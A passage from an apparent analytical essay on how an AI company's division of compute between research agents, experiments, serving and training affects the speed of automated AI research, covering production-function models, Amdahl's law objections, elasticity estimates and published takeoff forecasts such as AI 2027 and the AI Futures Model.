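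Aschenbrenner doesn't derive the tenfold speedup from the number of agents, so it hardly depends on his assumption that they get half of the fleet. Suppose that progress rises with a fixed power of research effort, and that a millionfold increase in effort makes progress 10 times faster. If the agents got Dean's 6% of the fleet instead of 50%, progress would still be 7 times faster (own calculation). Aschenbrenner writes that the exact number of researchers doesn't matter much beyond showing that the idea is plausible.

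The extra compute he hopes to get by training models on inference chips is separate from this argument, because it would come from additional chips rather than better use of the same ones. The gain therefore depends on how the company has divided its compute beforehand. In Dean's 2026 column, experiments have 6% of compute, while serving, synthetic data and monitoring have 50%. Moving that 50% to experiments would give them about nine times as much compute. By the last quarter of 2027, experiments have 35% and the other three have 39%, so the same move would only double experiment compute (own calculation). A company can make this gain only once, and in *AI 2027* OpenBrain has already made much of it by then.

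In what Aschenbrenner considers perhaps the best counterargument, his friend James Bradbury asks why, if more researchers speed up progress so much, tens of thousands of academics contribute less than the thousand or so people who work on algorithms inside AI labs. Bradbury's answer is that the academics lack compute. Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand of them are comparable in quality, that most worked on other problems until recently, and that they don't know what lab researchers know. He adds that Google DeepMind is rumoured to have far more experiment compute than OpenAI without getting far ahead of it. The academics differ from lab researchers in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of compute, and a rumour about DeepMind can't establish that compute matters less than Bradbury thinks.

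He also has to show that progress wouldn't stall as ideas became harder to find. He estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while the number of researchers at a leading lab grew perhaps tenfold, so each generation of automated researchers should make more than enough progress to produce the next. But he credits the whole improvement to people. Labs also acquired many more chips for experiments during those years, and these presumably account for part of the gain. If so, the returns to research effort alone are lower than he calculates, and effort is mainly what grows in his scenario.

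### Does the slowest step limit the whole?

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, describes how the parts of a process that aren't sped up limit the speedup of the whole. If a tenth of the work takes as long as before, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast. Applied to AI research, the law would rule out a multiplier of 250 unless AI sped up nearly all of the work.

Kokotajlo and Lifland answer that speed isn't the only thing that can improve. They imagine an AI that is excellent at choosing experiments but doesn't help carry them out, a task that takes half of researchers' time. If the experiments are good enough, progress could still more than double.

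The LessWrong post *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, by the blogger behind Second Thoughts, objects that research isn't simply the product of two factors. Research also includes cleaning data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and much else, and good choices in one activity won't make up for delays in all the others. In the discussion below the post, the blogger imagined 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI gave little help with ten of them, research could go at most 100 times as fast.

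Ryan Greenblatt, who isn't one of the scenario's authors, was the first to point out that a superhuman AI researcher must, by definition, outdo people at whatever task would otherwise hold it back. An AI that was useless at ten necessary activities wouldn't have reached the milestone. Comments from Kokotajlo and Lifland supported his reply. The writer accepted it in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"* and withdrew the objection in its original form.

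However, if a superhuman researcher has to be good at nearly everything, it will be harder to build, and four years of human work may be too little to get there from a superhuman coder. Lifland answered that long coding projects already demand vague, hard-to-check judgement, so an AI that could complete them would have most of what it needed for research. He granted that the team had not justified this thoroughly. He also said he would treat data collection separately from the activities the multiplier covers. If some new ability required data from real customers or laboratories, the multiplier would not cover the slowest step. On this problem, *Takeoff Forecast* offers only the expectation that synthetic data will help.

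Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* also raises the problem at the first milestone, where Greenblatt's reply is weaker because a superhuman coder needs to master only the engineering. Programmers at AI companies spend much of their time on things other than writing code. If AI did its part of the work 30 times as fast and nothing else changed, that part would have to make up 83% of all research work for research to go five times as fast (own calculation). Kokotajlo and Lifland instead get the fivefold speedup from better use of chips, so their estimate depends on the claim that fast, careful coding can make experiments several times more productive while people still choose them.

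The higher multipliers raise the same issue on a larger scale. Second Thoughts shows how a speedup of 2,500 might come about through four improvements, each remarkable on its own: choosing experiments ten times better, learning five times more from each, avoiding the bugs that would have ruined half of them, and using a twenty-fifth of the compute for each one. A commenter who defended the forecast against Amdahl's law agreed that compute was the real constraint, but argued that much better taste and flawless execution could make a given amount of experiment compute more than 100 times as useful. As evidence, the commenter said that the median employee of an AI company is probably ten times worse at using compute than the best one, with no sign that the gains level off at the top.

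Another argument in the discussion uses an imaginary AI company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 researchers, all of them mediocre and working at a hundredth of normal speed. It would surely make much slower progress than OpenAI. If worse and slower researchers can reduce progress that much, better and faster ones ought to be able to raise it. Second Thoughts still suspected that other activities would limit the gain. The comparison is also weak because the slow company has too few people to make full use of its chips, so adding labour helps a great deal. OpenBrain's agents are already short of chips, and the example doesn't show how much extra labour would help there.

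## Research agents against experiments: how the split changes the speedup

OpenBrain's agents produce more ideas than its chips can test, so the value of adding agents depends on how far thinking can replace testing. Economists describe such relations with a production function, a formula for how much output given amounts of inputs produce. Here the inputs are experiment compute and research labour from people and agents. The output is research effort, which determines how fast a company improves its algorithms.

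### Two inputs and one weight

The simplest version is the Cobb-Douglas function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results:

research effort = labour^a × experiments^(1 − a)

The exponent a is labour's weight, a number between 0 and 1. Doubling labour raises research effort by 41% if the weight is 0.5, but by only 11% if it is 0.15. Doubling both inputs doubles effort whatever the weight.

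In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) convert effort into progress by raising it to a further power, λ. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling effort makes progress 1.4 times as fast. Because λ applies to labour and experiments alike, it changes the size of a speedup but not the best way to divide chips between them.

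To find the best division, suppose that agents supply all the labour and that their output is proportional to their chips.

1. One more chip for the agents raises effort by a fraction equal to a ÷ (agents' chips).
2. One more chip for experiments raises it by (1 − a) ÷ (experiments' chips).
3. If one of these gains is larger, the company should move chips to that use. It has nothing left to gain when they are equal, which is when agents' chips ÷ experiments' chips = a ÷ (1 − a).

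Agents and experiments should therefore get compute in the ratio of their exponents. With a labour weight of 0.3, agents would get 30% of the chips that the two uses share. The best split stays the same however productive the agents are, although making them ten times as productive raises effort by a factor of 10^a.

In the last quarter of 2027, Dean gives agents 6% of the company's compute and experiments 35%. If that is the best division, labour's weight is 6/41, or about 0.15. Aschenbrenner's even split implies a weight of 0.5 (own calculation). Dean didn't use such a formula, so 0.15 is only what his guess implies. The method also fails when people still do much of the research, because the company then needs fewer agents for the same amount of labour. Dean's shares would give a weight of 0.4 for 2026 and 0.22 for the second quarter of 2027.

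Misjudging the weight reduces a company's research effort only moderately. If the true weight is 0.15 and the company splits its chips evenly, it loses 24% of its research effort. If the true weight is 0.5 and it uses Dean's 6-to-35 split between agents and experiments, it loses 29%, which it could make up in about three and a half months if its compute grows 3.4-fold a year. Small errors have little effect. At a weight of 0.15, giving agents 4% or 10% of the company's compute instead of 6%, and adjusting the experiments' share to keep the total the same, would reduce research effort by 1% or 3%, respectively (own calculation).

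Aschenbrenner's even split doesn't fit well with his tenfold speedup. At a weight of 0.5, a millionfold increase in labour would raise effort a thousandfold. A tenfold increase requires a weight of one-sixth, which makes the best split one chip for agents to five for experiments, close to Dean's. A λ of one-third would reconcile the even split with the tenfold speedup, but a company that doubled its researchers and chips would then progress only 26% faster (own calculation).

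### When agents can't replace experiments

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes a particular answer to how easily labour can replace experiments. The constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function leaves this open:

research effort = [a × labour^r + (1 − a) × experiments^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to experiments, a cost-minimising company uses about σ% more experiment compute per unit of labour. At σ = 1, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the total. At zero, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra agents alone add nothing. If both inputs are measured relative to their present amounts, a is still the agents' share in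 the best present split.

If labour and experiments are complements, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. At an elasticity of 0.5 and Dean's late-2027 weight, unlimited labour would raise research effort by only about 17%, compared with 67% at his 2026 weight of 0.4 (own calculation).

The best division now also depends on how productive the agents are. If each agent chip does q times as much work, the best ratio of experiment chips to agent chips is multiplied by q^(1 − σ). More productive agents should therefore get a smaller share of the chips if the inputs are complements and a larger share if they are substitutes.

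Dean's ratio of experiments to agents rises 2.5-fold between the first and last quarters of 2027. This would imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.6 if the work done by each agent chip grew tenfold in that time, or 0.8 if it grew a hundredfold (own calculation). Dean holds the agents at 6% because of a shortage of experiments, which is also an argument that agents and experiments are complements.

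These elasticities are hard to reconcile with the speed of the story. At an elasticity of 0.8, unlimited labour combined with Dean's fivefold growth in experiment compute would raise research effort at most 22-fold during those quarters (own calculation), while the story's progress multiplier rises from 4 to 2,000. The agents would also have to learn far more from each experiment. In the formula, that has the same effect as running more experiments, so it would raise the 22-fold limit. Aschenbrenner makes this kind of claim, arguing that agents will get ten times as much out of each chip. The story's speed therefore depends more on how much better the agents are at choosing and running tests than on how many agents there are.

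### Giving research all the customers' chips

This table shows the gains if the company stopped serving customers and gave the chips that served them to research. It uses Dean's shares and expresses each gain as the time the company's compute would take to grow by the same factor at 3.4-fold a year (own calculation).

| | 2026 | Late 2027 (racing) |
|---|---|---|
| Serving's share of compute | 28% | 13% |
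| Experiment compute, if experiments get all of it | 5.7 times as much | 1.37 times as much |
| Equivalent growth time | 17 months | 3 months |
| Agent compute, if agents get all of it | 8 times as much | 3.2 times as much |
| Equivalent growth time | 20 months | 11 months |

In 2026, experiments have so few chips that adding the customers' chips would give them almost six times as many. By late 2027, experiments have more than twice as many chips as serving does, so adding the customers' chips would save the company only three months of growth. The company would also give up all its sales, which pay for that growth.

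The next table converts these changes into research effort, assuming that Dean's existing split between agents and experiments was the best one for each period (own calculation).

| Who gets the customers' chips | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026: experiments | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 3.3 times |
| 2026: agents | 1.5 times | 2.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 2026: both, in the old ratio | 3.8 times | 3.8 times | 3.8 times |
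| Late 2027: experiments | 1.30 times | 1.31 times | 1.31 times |
| Late 2027: agents | 1.11 times | 1.18 times | 1.24 times |
| Late 2027: both, in the old ratio | 1.32 times | 1.32 times | 1.32 times |

The elasticity matters most when the company gives all the extra chips to one use. If it keeps the old ratio, both inputs grow by the same proportion and the elasticity makes no difference. In late 2027, experiments already have 85% of the compute the two uses share, so giving them all the extra chips is almost the same as keeping the ratio. Research effort would then rise by about 30% at any of the three elasticities.

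The figures for 2026 are less reliable because people still do much of the work. If agents supplied half of the labour, eight times as many agents would provide only 4.5 times as much labour. At an elasticity of 1 and the same weight, research effort would rise 1.8-fold instead of 2.3-fold. All the figures in the table assume that λ is 1. If λ were 0.5, the largest gain in 2026 would fall from 3.8-fold to 1.9-fold, and the largest gain in late 2027 from 32% to 15% (own calculation).

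In the forecast, serving's share of computing power falls by five percentage points between the third and fourth quarters of 2027. If all five go to experiments, the experiments' share rises from 30% to 35%. At an elasticity of 1, this adds about 14% to research effort (own calculation). That gain matters to a company in a close race, but it is tiny compared with the jump in the progress multiplier in the same quarter.

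### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from the staff and compute that AI companies used between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that could easily replace labour with compute should have responded by using far more compute per employee. They therefore fitted this equation:

ln(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

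If wages double relative to the price of compute, an elasticity of 2.58 implies that a company uses six times as much compute per employee (own calculation), while an elasticity of zero implies no change.

Their data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023. Each of the 27 observations is for one company in one year. The headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. Some wage figures come from company accounts, and the rest from sources such as job postings and salary websites. Compute prices are rental rates, adjusted for the speed of the chips each company probably used.

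The research compute figures are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu took Epoch AI's estimates of each company's training compute and assumed that research compute was always one-third of that, because The Information had reported this ratio for OpenAI's spending in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. That estimate counts any training that didn't directly produce a public model as an experiment, so the split depends heavily on how experiments are defined. If the ratio of research to training compute also changed over the years, the elasticity estimates could be badly wrong.

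Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of the model. The first measures experiments by their raw compute. The second counts how many experiments near the size of the company's largest models that compute could pay for:

frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute

The variable x accounts for researchers learning from tests smaller than the main training run. If a test a thousandth the size is enough, x is 1,000. A constant x doesn't affect the estimate of σ. The second version adds the logarithm of training compute to the regression. The results are below, with the main estimate first.

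| Estimate of σ | Raw compute | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for other influences | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Labour and compute are strong substitutes in the first version, while research in the second needs labour and frontier experiments in almost fixed proportions.

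Both versions start from the fact that wages made up a falling share of companies' research spending, while compute made up a growing share. One version uses the price of raw compute, which was falling relative to wages, so companies must have been replacing labour with compute. The other uses the cost of a frontier experiment, which rose relative to wages because models grew so fast. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

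The second result is weaker than its close fit suggests. Because research compute is always one-third of training compute in these data, the added variable is almost the same as the numerator on the left-hand side of the equation. The regression can therefore explain most of the variation automatically, and the rest mainly reflects how headcount responded to wages and prices. The first result has problems too. Whitfill and Wu describe their robustness checks as qualitatively similar, but an elasticity of 0.89 makes labour and compute mild complements. They also point out that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't have changed the estimate.

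At an elasticity of 0.89, adding agents can still raise research effort a lot if labour's weight is high. Unlimited labour would raise effort at most about 70-fold at Dean's 2026 weight, but less than fourfold at his late-2027 weight (own calculation). When the elasticity is near 1, labour's weight is therefore more informative than whether the inputs are classed as complements or substitutes.

### How large an experiment has to be

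The disagreement is about whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If researchers can still use a billion-parameter test to learn what works in a model a thousand times larger, cheaper chips let them run more and more tests. But if test models must be nearly as large as the largest models, growth in total compute doesn't allow more tests as long as the compute used for training grows equally fast.

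On that second view, how the company divides its compute matters more than how much it has. In Dean's table, experiments have 0.15 times as much compute as training runs in 2026 and 1.75 times as much in late 2027. The number of frontier experiments the company could run at once therefore rises almost twelvefold, entirely because the shares change (own calculation). Moving the customers' chips to experiments in 2026 would also be worth more than the 17 months of growth in the earlier table, because growth at constant shares would not increase that number.

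Some evidence suggests that scale matters. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and others that algorithmic progress in pre-training has been about 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. An improvement that helps mainly large models may not show up in a small test. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because companies kept building larger ones. A company that stopped scaling up might find different methods.

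The answer affects whether progress could keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which Whitfill and Wu call a software-only intelligence explosion. They use φ for the effect of past progress on the search for new ideas. If φ is below 1, each further proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. With λ at 1, their conditions for an explosion are:

| Elasticity | Condition |
|---|---|
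| Above 1 | φ above 0 |
| Exactly 1, even split | φ above 0.5 |
| Exactly 1, Dean's late-2027 split | φ above 0.85 |
| Below 1 | φ above 1 |

The two middle rows use the weights implied by the forecasts (own calculation). Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition fairly implausible because it would allow human researchers alone to set off an explosion.

Their model assumes that better algorithms let the company run more agents but don't reduce the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the compute needed for both, agents and experiments grow together, and the condition in the first row is enough at any elasticity. A company could do this by keeping its models at the same level of ability and training them with less and less compute. If it uses the savings to train better models instead, its experiments will need more compute too, and the frontier-experiments version still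 applies.

All these estimates come from years when people did almost all of the research. They can show what companies did when they could hire more people of roughly the same ability, but not what a much better researcher would achieve with the same chips. Companies may also have bought compute for reasons other than research, or hired slowly because new staff take time to train, and either would bias the estimates.

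### Asking researchers and testing agents

Another approach is to ask researchers how much their progress depends on compute. The two surveys that Kokotajlo and Lifland used for their progress multipliers suggest a very different split from Dean's.

The poll of AI safety researchers gave a speed of 60% of normal with a tenth of the compute, which they adjusted to 40%. The adjusted figure corresponds to an exponent of 0.40 on experiments. The survey of AI company employees gave a roughly tenfold speedup of algorithmic progress with 900 times as much labour, which corresponds to an exponent of 0.34 on labour. Together, the two exponents give labour a weight of 0.46 (own calculation).

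At this weight, agents would get 19% of the company's compute in late 2027 and experiments 22%, instead of 6% and 35%. Labour's weight would be 0.60 with the unadjusted 60%, and 0.33 with the poll's lowest answer, 20% (own calculation). All three weights are at least twice Dean's 0.15. The surveys are tiny, and the respondents had to imagine conditions they had never worked in. An elasticity below 1 could also explain the difference, since labour's weight would then fall as agents became more plentiful. But the two supplements to *AI 2027* differ on how much experiments matter.

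Cunningham and colleagues propose a more direct survey. Managers at AI companies would estimate how much more progress they'd make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The answers would show whether labour and compute are complements or substitutes. Under Cobb-Douglas, the product of the first two gains equals the third. The inputs are complements if the product is smaller than the third gain, and substitutes if it is larger. For example, if doubling either input alone gave 1.3 times as much progress and doubling both gave twice as much, the product would be 1.69, so the inputs would be complements (own calculation).

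A randomised trial would be better evidence than opinions, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and experiment compute. They say this would be expensive, but that a company could use agents instead of people. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that could support part of such a trial. An agent gets a fixed budget, sees how much of it each operation uses, and decides how to divide it between generating data, training candidate models and evaluating them. Testers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. To estimate the elasticity, they would also need to vary the amount of agent labour separately.

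*TasteVal* (2026) tests the choice of experiments separately from their execution. The researcher under test has 40 hours of computing time on a single H100 and decides which experiments to run, while a separate coding agent carries them out. Because the compute is fixed and the researcher writes no experiment code, differences in results should mostly reflect judgement in choosing experiments. That judgement would have to improve enormously for research in late 2027 to move as fast as it does in the story.

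### The case for a five-to-one split

One argument for giving experiments most of the compute is that agents cost little to run. It came up in the comments on the LessWrong post *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* A participant objected that AI engineers would use up compute a company needs for experiments, and a commenter replied with an estimate of what the engineers would cost.

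The commenter imagined managing 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. Each would work a quarter of the time and otherwise wait for things such as experiments. At 70 tokens a second and $15 per million tokens, the copies would cost about $400,000 a year, not counting the text they read. If each researcher also had 2,000 chips for experiments, at $2 an hour each, the chips would cost $35 million a year per researcher. The commenter concluded that by the time such agents mattered, a company would probably spend at least five times as much on experiments as on inference, and perhaps far more if the agents didn't need to reason at length.

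The example gives a ratio of about 85 to 1 (own calculation), so a ratio of five allows for much larger models and longer reasoning. The estimate for agents has held up fairly well. OpenAI's figures for August 2026 imply that its researchers each used, on average, inference worth at least $340,000 a year, if they worked every day (own calculation). The 2,000 chips per researcher are only an assumption, and the ratio depends almost entirely on them.

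The fact that agents take little compute to run also doesn't justify the split by itself. Under Cobb-Douglas, when each agent needs less compute, a company runs more agents and gives them the same share of its compute as before. A five-to-one ratio of experiments to agents therefore requires a labour weight of one-sixth, however much compute each agent needs. Agents that need less compute should end up with a smaller share only if labour and experiments are complements, so the commenter's argument holds only if the labour weight is low or the elasticity of substitution is below 1.

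Complements can become less strict over time. In an example from the same discussion, OpenAI's employees spend half their time writing code and half waiting for training runs that can't go any faster. Another participant calculated that if they wrote code ten times as fast, they would get about 80% more done. The commenter agreed, but added that the company would probably reorganise its work so that people spent less time waiting. An elasticity measured soon after agents arrive may therefore be lower than one measured after a company has had time to adapt.

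### Reading the weights from spending

Cunningham and colleagues use a general version of the best-split rule. If a company spends its research budget as efficiently as possible, the share it spends on each input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. Outsiders could then read these weights for human labour, experiment compute and research agents from the company's accounts. Even if the company isn't efficient, its spending shows what it believes each input is worth.

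AI companies don't publish the necessary figures. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what share of research spending goes on inference. The closest figure is in a model family announcement, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which reports that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. OpenAI didn't give the starting share, but it can't have been above 1%. To reach one-sixth of research compute, as in a five-to-one split, it would have had to start at about 0.17% (own calculation). The growth doesn't show that agents and experiments are substitutes, because agents were taking over work that people had done.

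Two of the nine people who wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* are Whitfill and Wu, and the paper describes their earlier estimates of the elasticity as inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues avoid choosing one and calculate how useful better AI would have to be for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure ability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Their model has three terms:

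1. A 1% increase in research effort raises algorithmic efficiency by about 1% in the long run. They base this on efficiency and research inputs both growing roughly threefold a year.
2. A 1% increase in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
3. One more point on the index raises research effort by some unknown percentage.

Progress sustains itself if the third effect exceeds about 15% a point. For a rough comparison, they use a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude had gained 16 points since its effect on engineers was last unclear, so the fourfold speedup works out to about 9% a point, compounded. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they expect each point to have a larger effect as models improve.

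The division between labour and experiments makes the gap wider. If research also needs experiments, a fourfold speedup of labour increases research effort less than fourfold. Under Cobb-Douglas, a labour weight of 0.5 reduces the 9% to about 4%, and Dean's late-2027 weight reduces it to little more than 1% (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues note the direction of this effect but don't adjust for it, and they leave how research taste enters the model to later work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which models how AI labour can replace human labour, also leaves aside how a company should divide compute among its uses in research.

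Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include the income from AI. Better AI models bring in more money, which pays for more experiments, more agents and larger training runs. A company that takes chips from customers gains research effort now but has less money for later growth, unless investors replace the lost revenue. According to Cunningham and colleagues, investors already provide most of the money that AI companies spend, so a company might be able to rely on them for a while.

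## Models that take the division of compute as an input

Dean specified a division of compute for each period. A simulation of AI progress needs a rule that gives the division at any date, and forecasters have tried several. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model follows a schedule, Epoch AI's GATE model uses an optimiser, and the AI Futures Model, which replaced the method behind *AI 2027*, keeps the percentages fixed. In forecasters' published sensitivity results, changing the assumptions about compute usually moves the forecast dates by about a year, while changing the assumptions about how quickly AI's abilities grow can move them by decades.

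### A schedule and an optimiser

Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model in 2023 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. The model estimates how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. He measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with the quality of the algorithms. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and put the model on a website, which it describes in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

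In Davidson's model, the fractions of compute that go to research follow a schedule. They start growing quickly after a "wake-up", when investors and companies recognise what AI is worth, and stop at a ceiling, so research compute gets a one-time boost. If the fraction for software research doubles every year after the wake-up while the world's compute grows 2.25-fold a year, as Dean projects, compute for software research grows 4.5-fold a year until the fraction reaches its ceiling, and 2.25-fold a year after that (own calculation).

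AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains how these fractions affect AI progress. Experiment compute, the compute that runs automated workers and the percentage of tasks AI can do together determine research inputs. Increasing these inputs improves software efficiency, with diminishing returns. Effective compute is software efficiency multiplied by training compute, and as it grows, AI can do more of the tasks.

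With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project reports that with the newer data the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

*GATE* (2025) simulates the whole economy. An optimisation routine, called the planner, sets how much to invest in AI and how to divide compute between training models and running them, trading off consumption now against growth later. Investment buys more compute, which makes AI more capable and lets it automate more work, and the extra output funds more investment. Expanding the stock of chips quickly is costly in the model. AI Futures Project reports that AGI arrives in 2034 under GATE's median settings.

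GATE calculates the division of compute, so a user can change it only by changing something else, such as the cost of expanding the stock of chips. In *Announcing GATE*, Epoch AI says that the default settings make the planner immediately put 20% of the world's output into AI, which it calls unrealistic. If the world's output is about $100 trillion a year, that is 200 times what Dean expects the leading company to spend on compute in 2027 (own calculation). Epoch AI's documentation advises users who get an unintuitive result to change the settings slightly and check whether the result persists, because the optimiser may have failed to find the best solution.

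GATE can't determine how much compute a company would take from its customers. It groups together all compute used to run AI throughout the economy, so it doesn't separate serving customers from running research agents. Its planner also acts for the whole world, so unlike OpenBrain, it has no competitors to stay ahead of.

### Fixed percentages in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 has 33 parameters. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, talked to the team for about an hour and then summarised the model in the discussion below *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the LessWrong version of the announcement. In his summary, the company always gives the same percentages of its compute to training, experiments and automated coders. Only its total compute changes, following a projection. The calculation then goes as follows:

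1. Training compute multiplied by software efficiency gives effective compute, the model's main measure of AI ability.
2. Effective compute determines what fraction of coding tasks AI can do, along an S-shaped curve. Once AI can do a task, each chip gets more of it done as effective compute rises.
3. The labour on each coding task is the work of human coders plus the work of the chips assigned to it. The model distributes people and chips among the tasks in the best possible way.
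4. Coding tasks are strong complements, with an elasticity of one-third (own calculation), so tasks that AI does badly hold back the rest.
5. The model takes roughly the square root of total coding labour, because a hundred extra coders help much less than making one coder a hundred times faster.
6. Coding labour and experiment compute together determine experiment throughput, the rate at which the company gets experiments done.
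7. Throughput multiplied by research taste gives research effort, which improves software efficiency. Each further improvement takes more effort than the last.

The sixth step uses the CES function:

experiment throughput = [a × (coding labour^0.5)^r + (1 − a) × (experiment compute^0.65)^r]^(1/r), where r = −0.155

This value of r corresponds to an elasticity of 0.87, which makes labour and experiments slight complements. Whitfill and Wu got almost the same elasticity, 0.89, from one version of their raw-compute estimate. The power of 0.65 means doubling experiment compute has less effect than doubling the number of useful experiments.

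The weight a comes from another of the forecasters' estimates, a 90% range of 2 to 201 for how many times faster research would go with unlimited coding labour. The geometric midpoint of that range is 20, which makes a about 0.37. With this weight, a company that lost 90% of its experiment compute would keep 38% of its throughput (own calculation), close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed in their takeoff forecast.

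The definition of the Automated Coder also includes a division of compute. Placed in a present-day company, such an AI would have to do as much coding by itself as the company's human coders do without AI, using at most 5% of the company's compute. *AI 2027* sets the same limit for its superhuman coder, but the Automated Coder doesn't have to outperform the human staff.

### What more compute buys in the model

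The next table shows the formula's results at three levels of coding labour relative to the present (own calculation). It assumes for simplicity that agents do all the coding.

| | Present coding labour | 100 times as much | 10,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment throughput | 1 | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Gain from doubling experiment compute | 32% | 37% | 41% |
| Gain from doubling the agents' compute | 14% | 10% | 8% |
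| Agents' share in the best split between agents and experiments | 31% | 24% | 18% |

Even 10,000 times as much coding labour makes experiments less than four times as fast. As coding labour grows, the best split gives experiments a larger share of compute, as in Dean's table. His late-2027 split gives agents 15% of the chips used for agents and experiments, a little below the lowest figure here.

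The AI Futures Model uses fixed percentages, so it leaves out the shift that *AI 2027* describes. Between 2026 and the end of 2027, Dean raises the experiments' share of compute from 6% to 35% and the agents' share from 4% to 6%. Under the model's formula, this change alone would raise throughput roughly 2.4-fold if coding labour were 100 times its present level (own calculation).

Dean halves the share for training over the same period, from 40% to 20%, which would offset part of that gain in effective compute. Software would have to become twice as efficient just to make up for the lost training compute. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, this would take seven or eight months at the normal pace and a little over three months at 2.4 times that pace (own calculation). The company's models would therefore be worse at first than if it had kept the old shares,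 but better within a few months.

In the model, compute used to run agents produces only code. Research taste depends on effective compute, not on how many agents the company runs or how long they think. So the savings Aschenbrenner hopes for, where agents think harder about experiments and run fewer of them, would have to come from better-trained models. A human researcher at the 99.9th percentile of taste gets 3.7 times as much out of each experiment as the median researcher. Once AI has better taste than some of the researchers, it replaces them, and the company's taste is the average of those who remain.

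One reader objected to treating taste as a general skill. In his view, researchers acquire it by running experiments and learning from the results, and it loses value as research moves into new territory. If so, experiments would improve researchers' judgement about what to test next as well as producing results, and the best split would give experiments a larger share of compute than the table suggests.

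### Published sensitivity results

With Lifland's median settings, the 2025 model behind *AI 2027* predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031, and AI Futures Project attributes the five years to these changes:

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before it can do all the coding | About 2 years |
| New estimates, mostly of how quickly time horizons grow | About 1 year |
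| Slower projected growth in the company's compute and staff | About 1 year |
| Counting experiment compute as well as labour | About 1 year |

The last row comes closest to testing how much experiments matter. In the old timelines model, labour was the only input to software progress, so a company with more AI labour could speed up without more chips for experiments. The row above it combines compute and staff, so if slower hiring causes some of the delay, slower compute growth alone must cause less than a year of it. Neither row shows what would happen if the company changed the percentages of compute it gives to each use.

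Other settings matter much more. In the model, each doubling of the time horizon can be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), also by Kwa, reports that the setting that controls this can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. Two settings that involve the division of compute can also stretch this period beyond six and a half years: how much research slows with a tenth of the experiment compute, and how fast it goes with unlimited coding labour.

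The growth of total compute also affects the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence. A reader noticed that less favourable horizon growth lengthened this period from 2.7 years to over four. One of the model's developers suspected that this was only because the period started later, when compute was growing more slowly. To check, he delayed the Automated Coder until about the start of 2040 in two different ways, and superintelligence took four years and two months both times. He later conceded that the settings could also affect the period by changing how efficiently AI codes. Kokotajlo wonders whether a late start might make the last stage extremely fast, since so many chips would have accumulated by then.

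In the model, a "taste-only singularity" occurs when better taste alone, without extra coding or compute, makes each doubling of AI's effect on research come faster than the last. This happens in 38% of simulations. With Lifland's median settings, each doubling takes about 20% longer than the one before, so progress can keep accelerating only with more compute or better coding. How much of the company's new compute goes to research matters more in simulations without a taste-only singularity.

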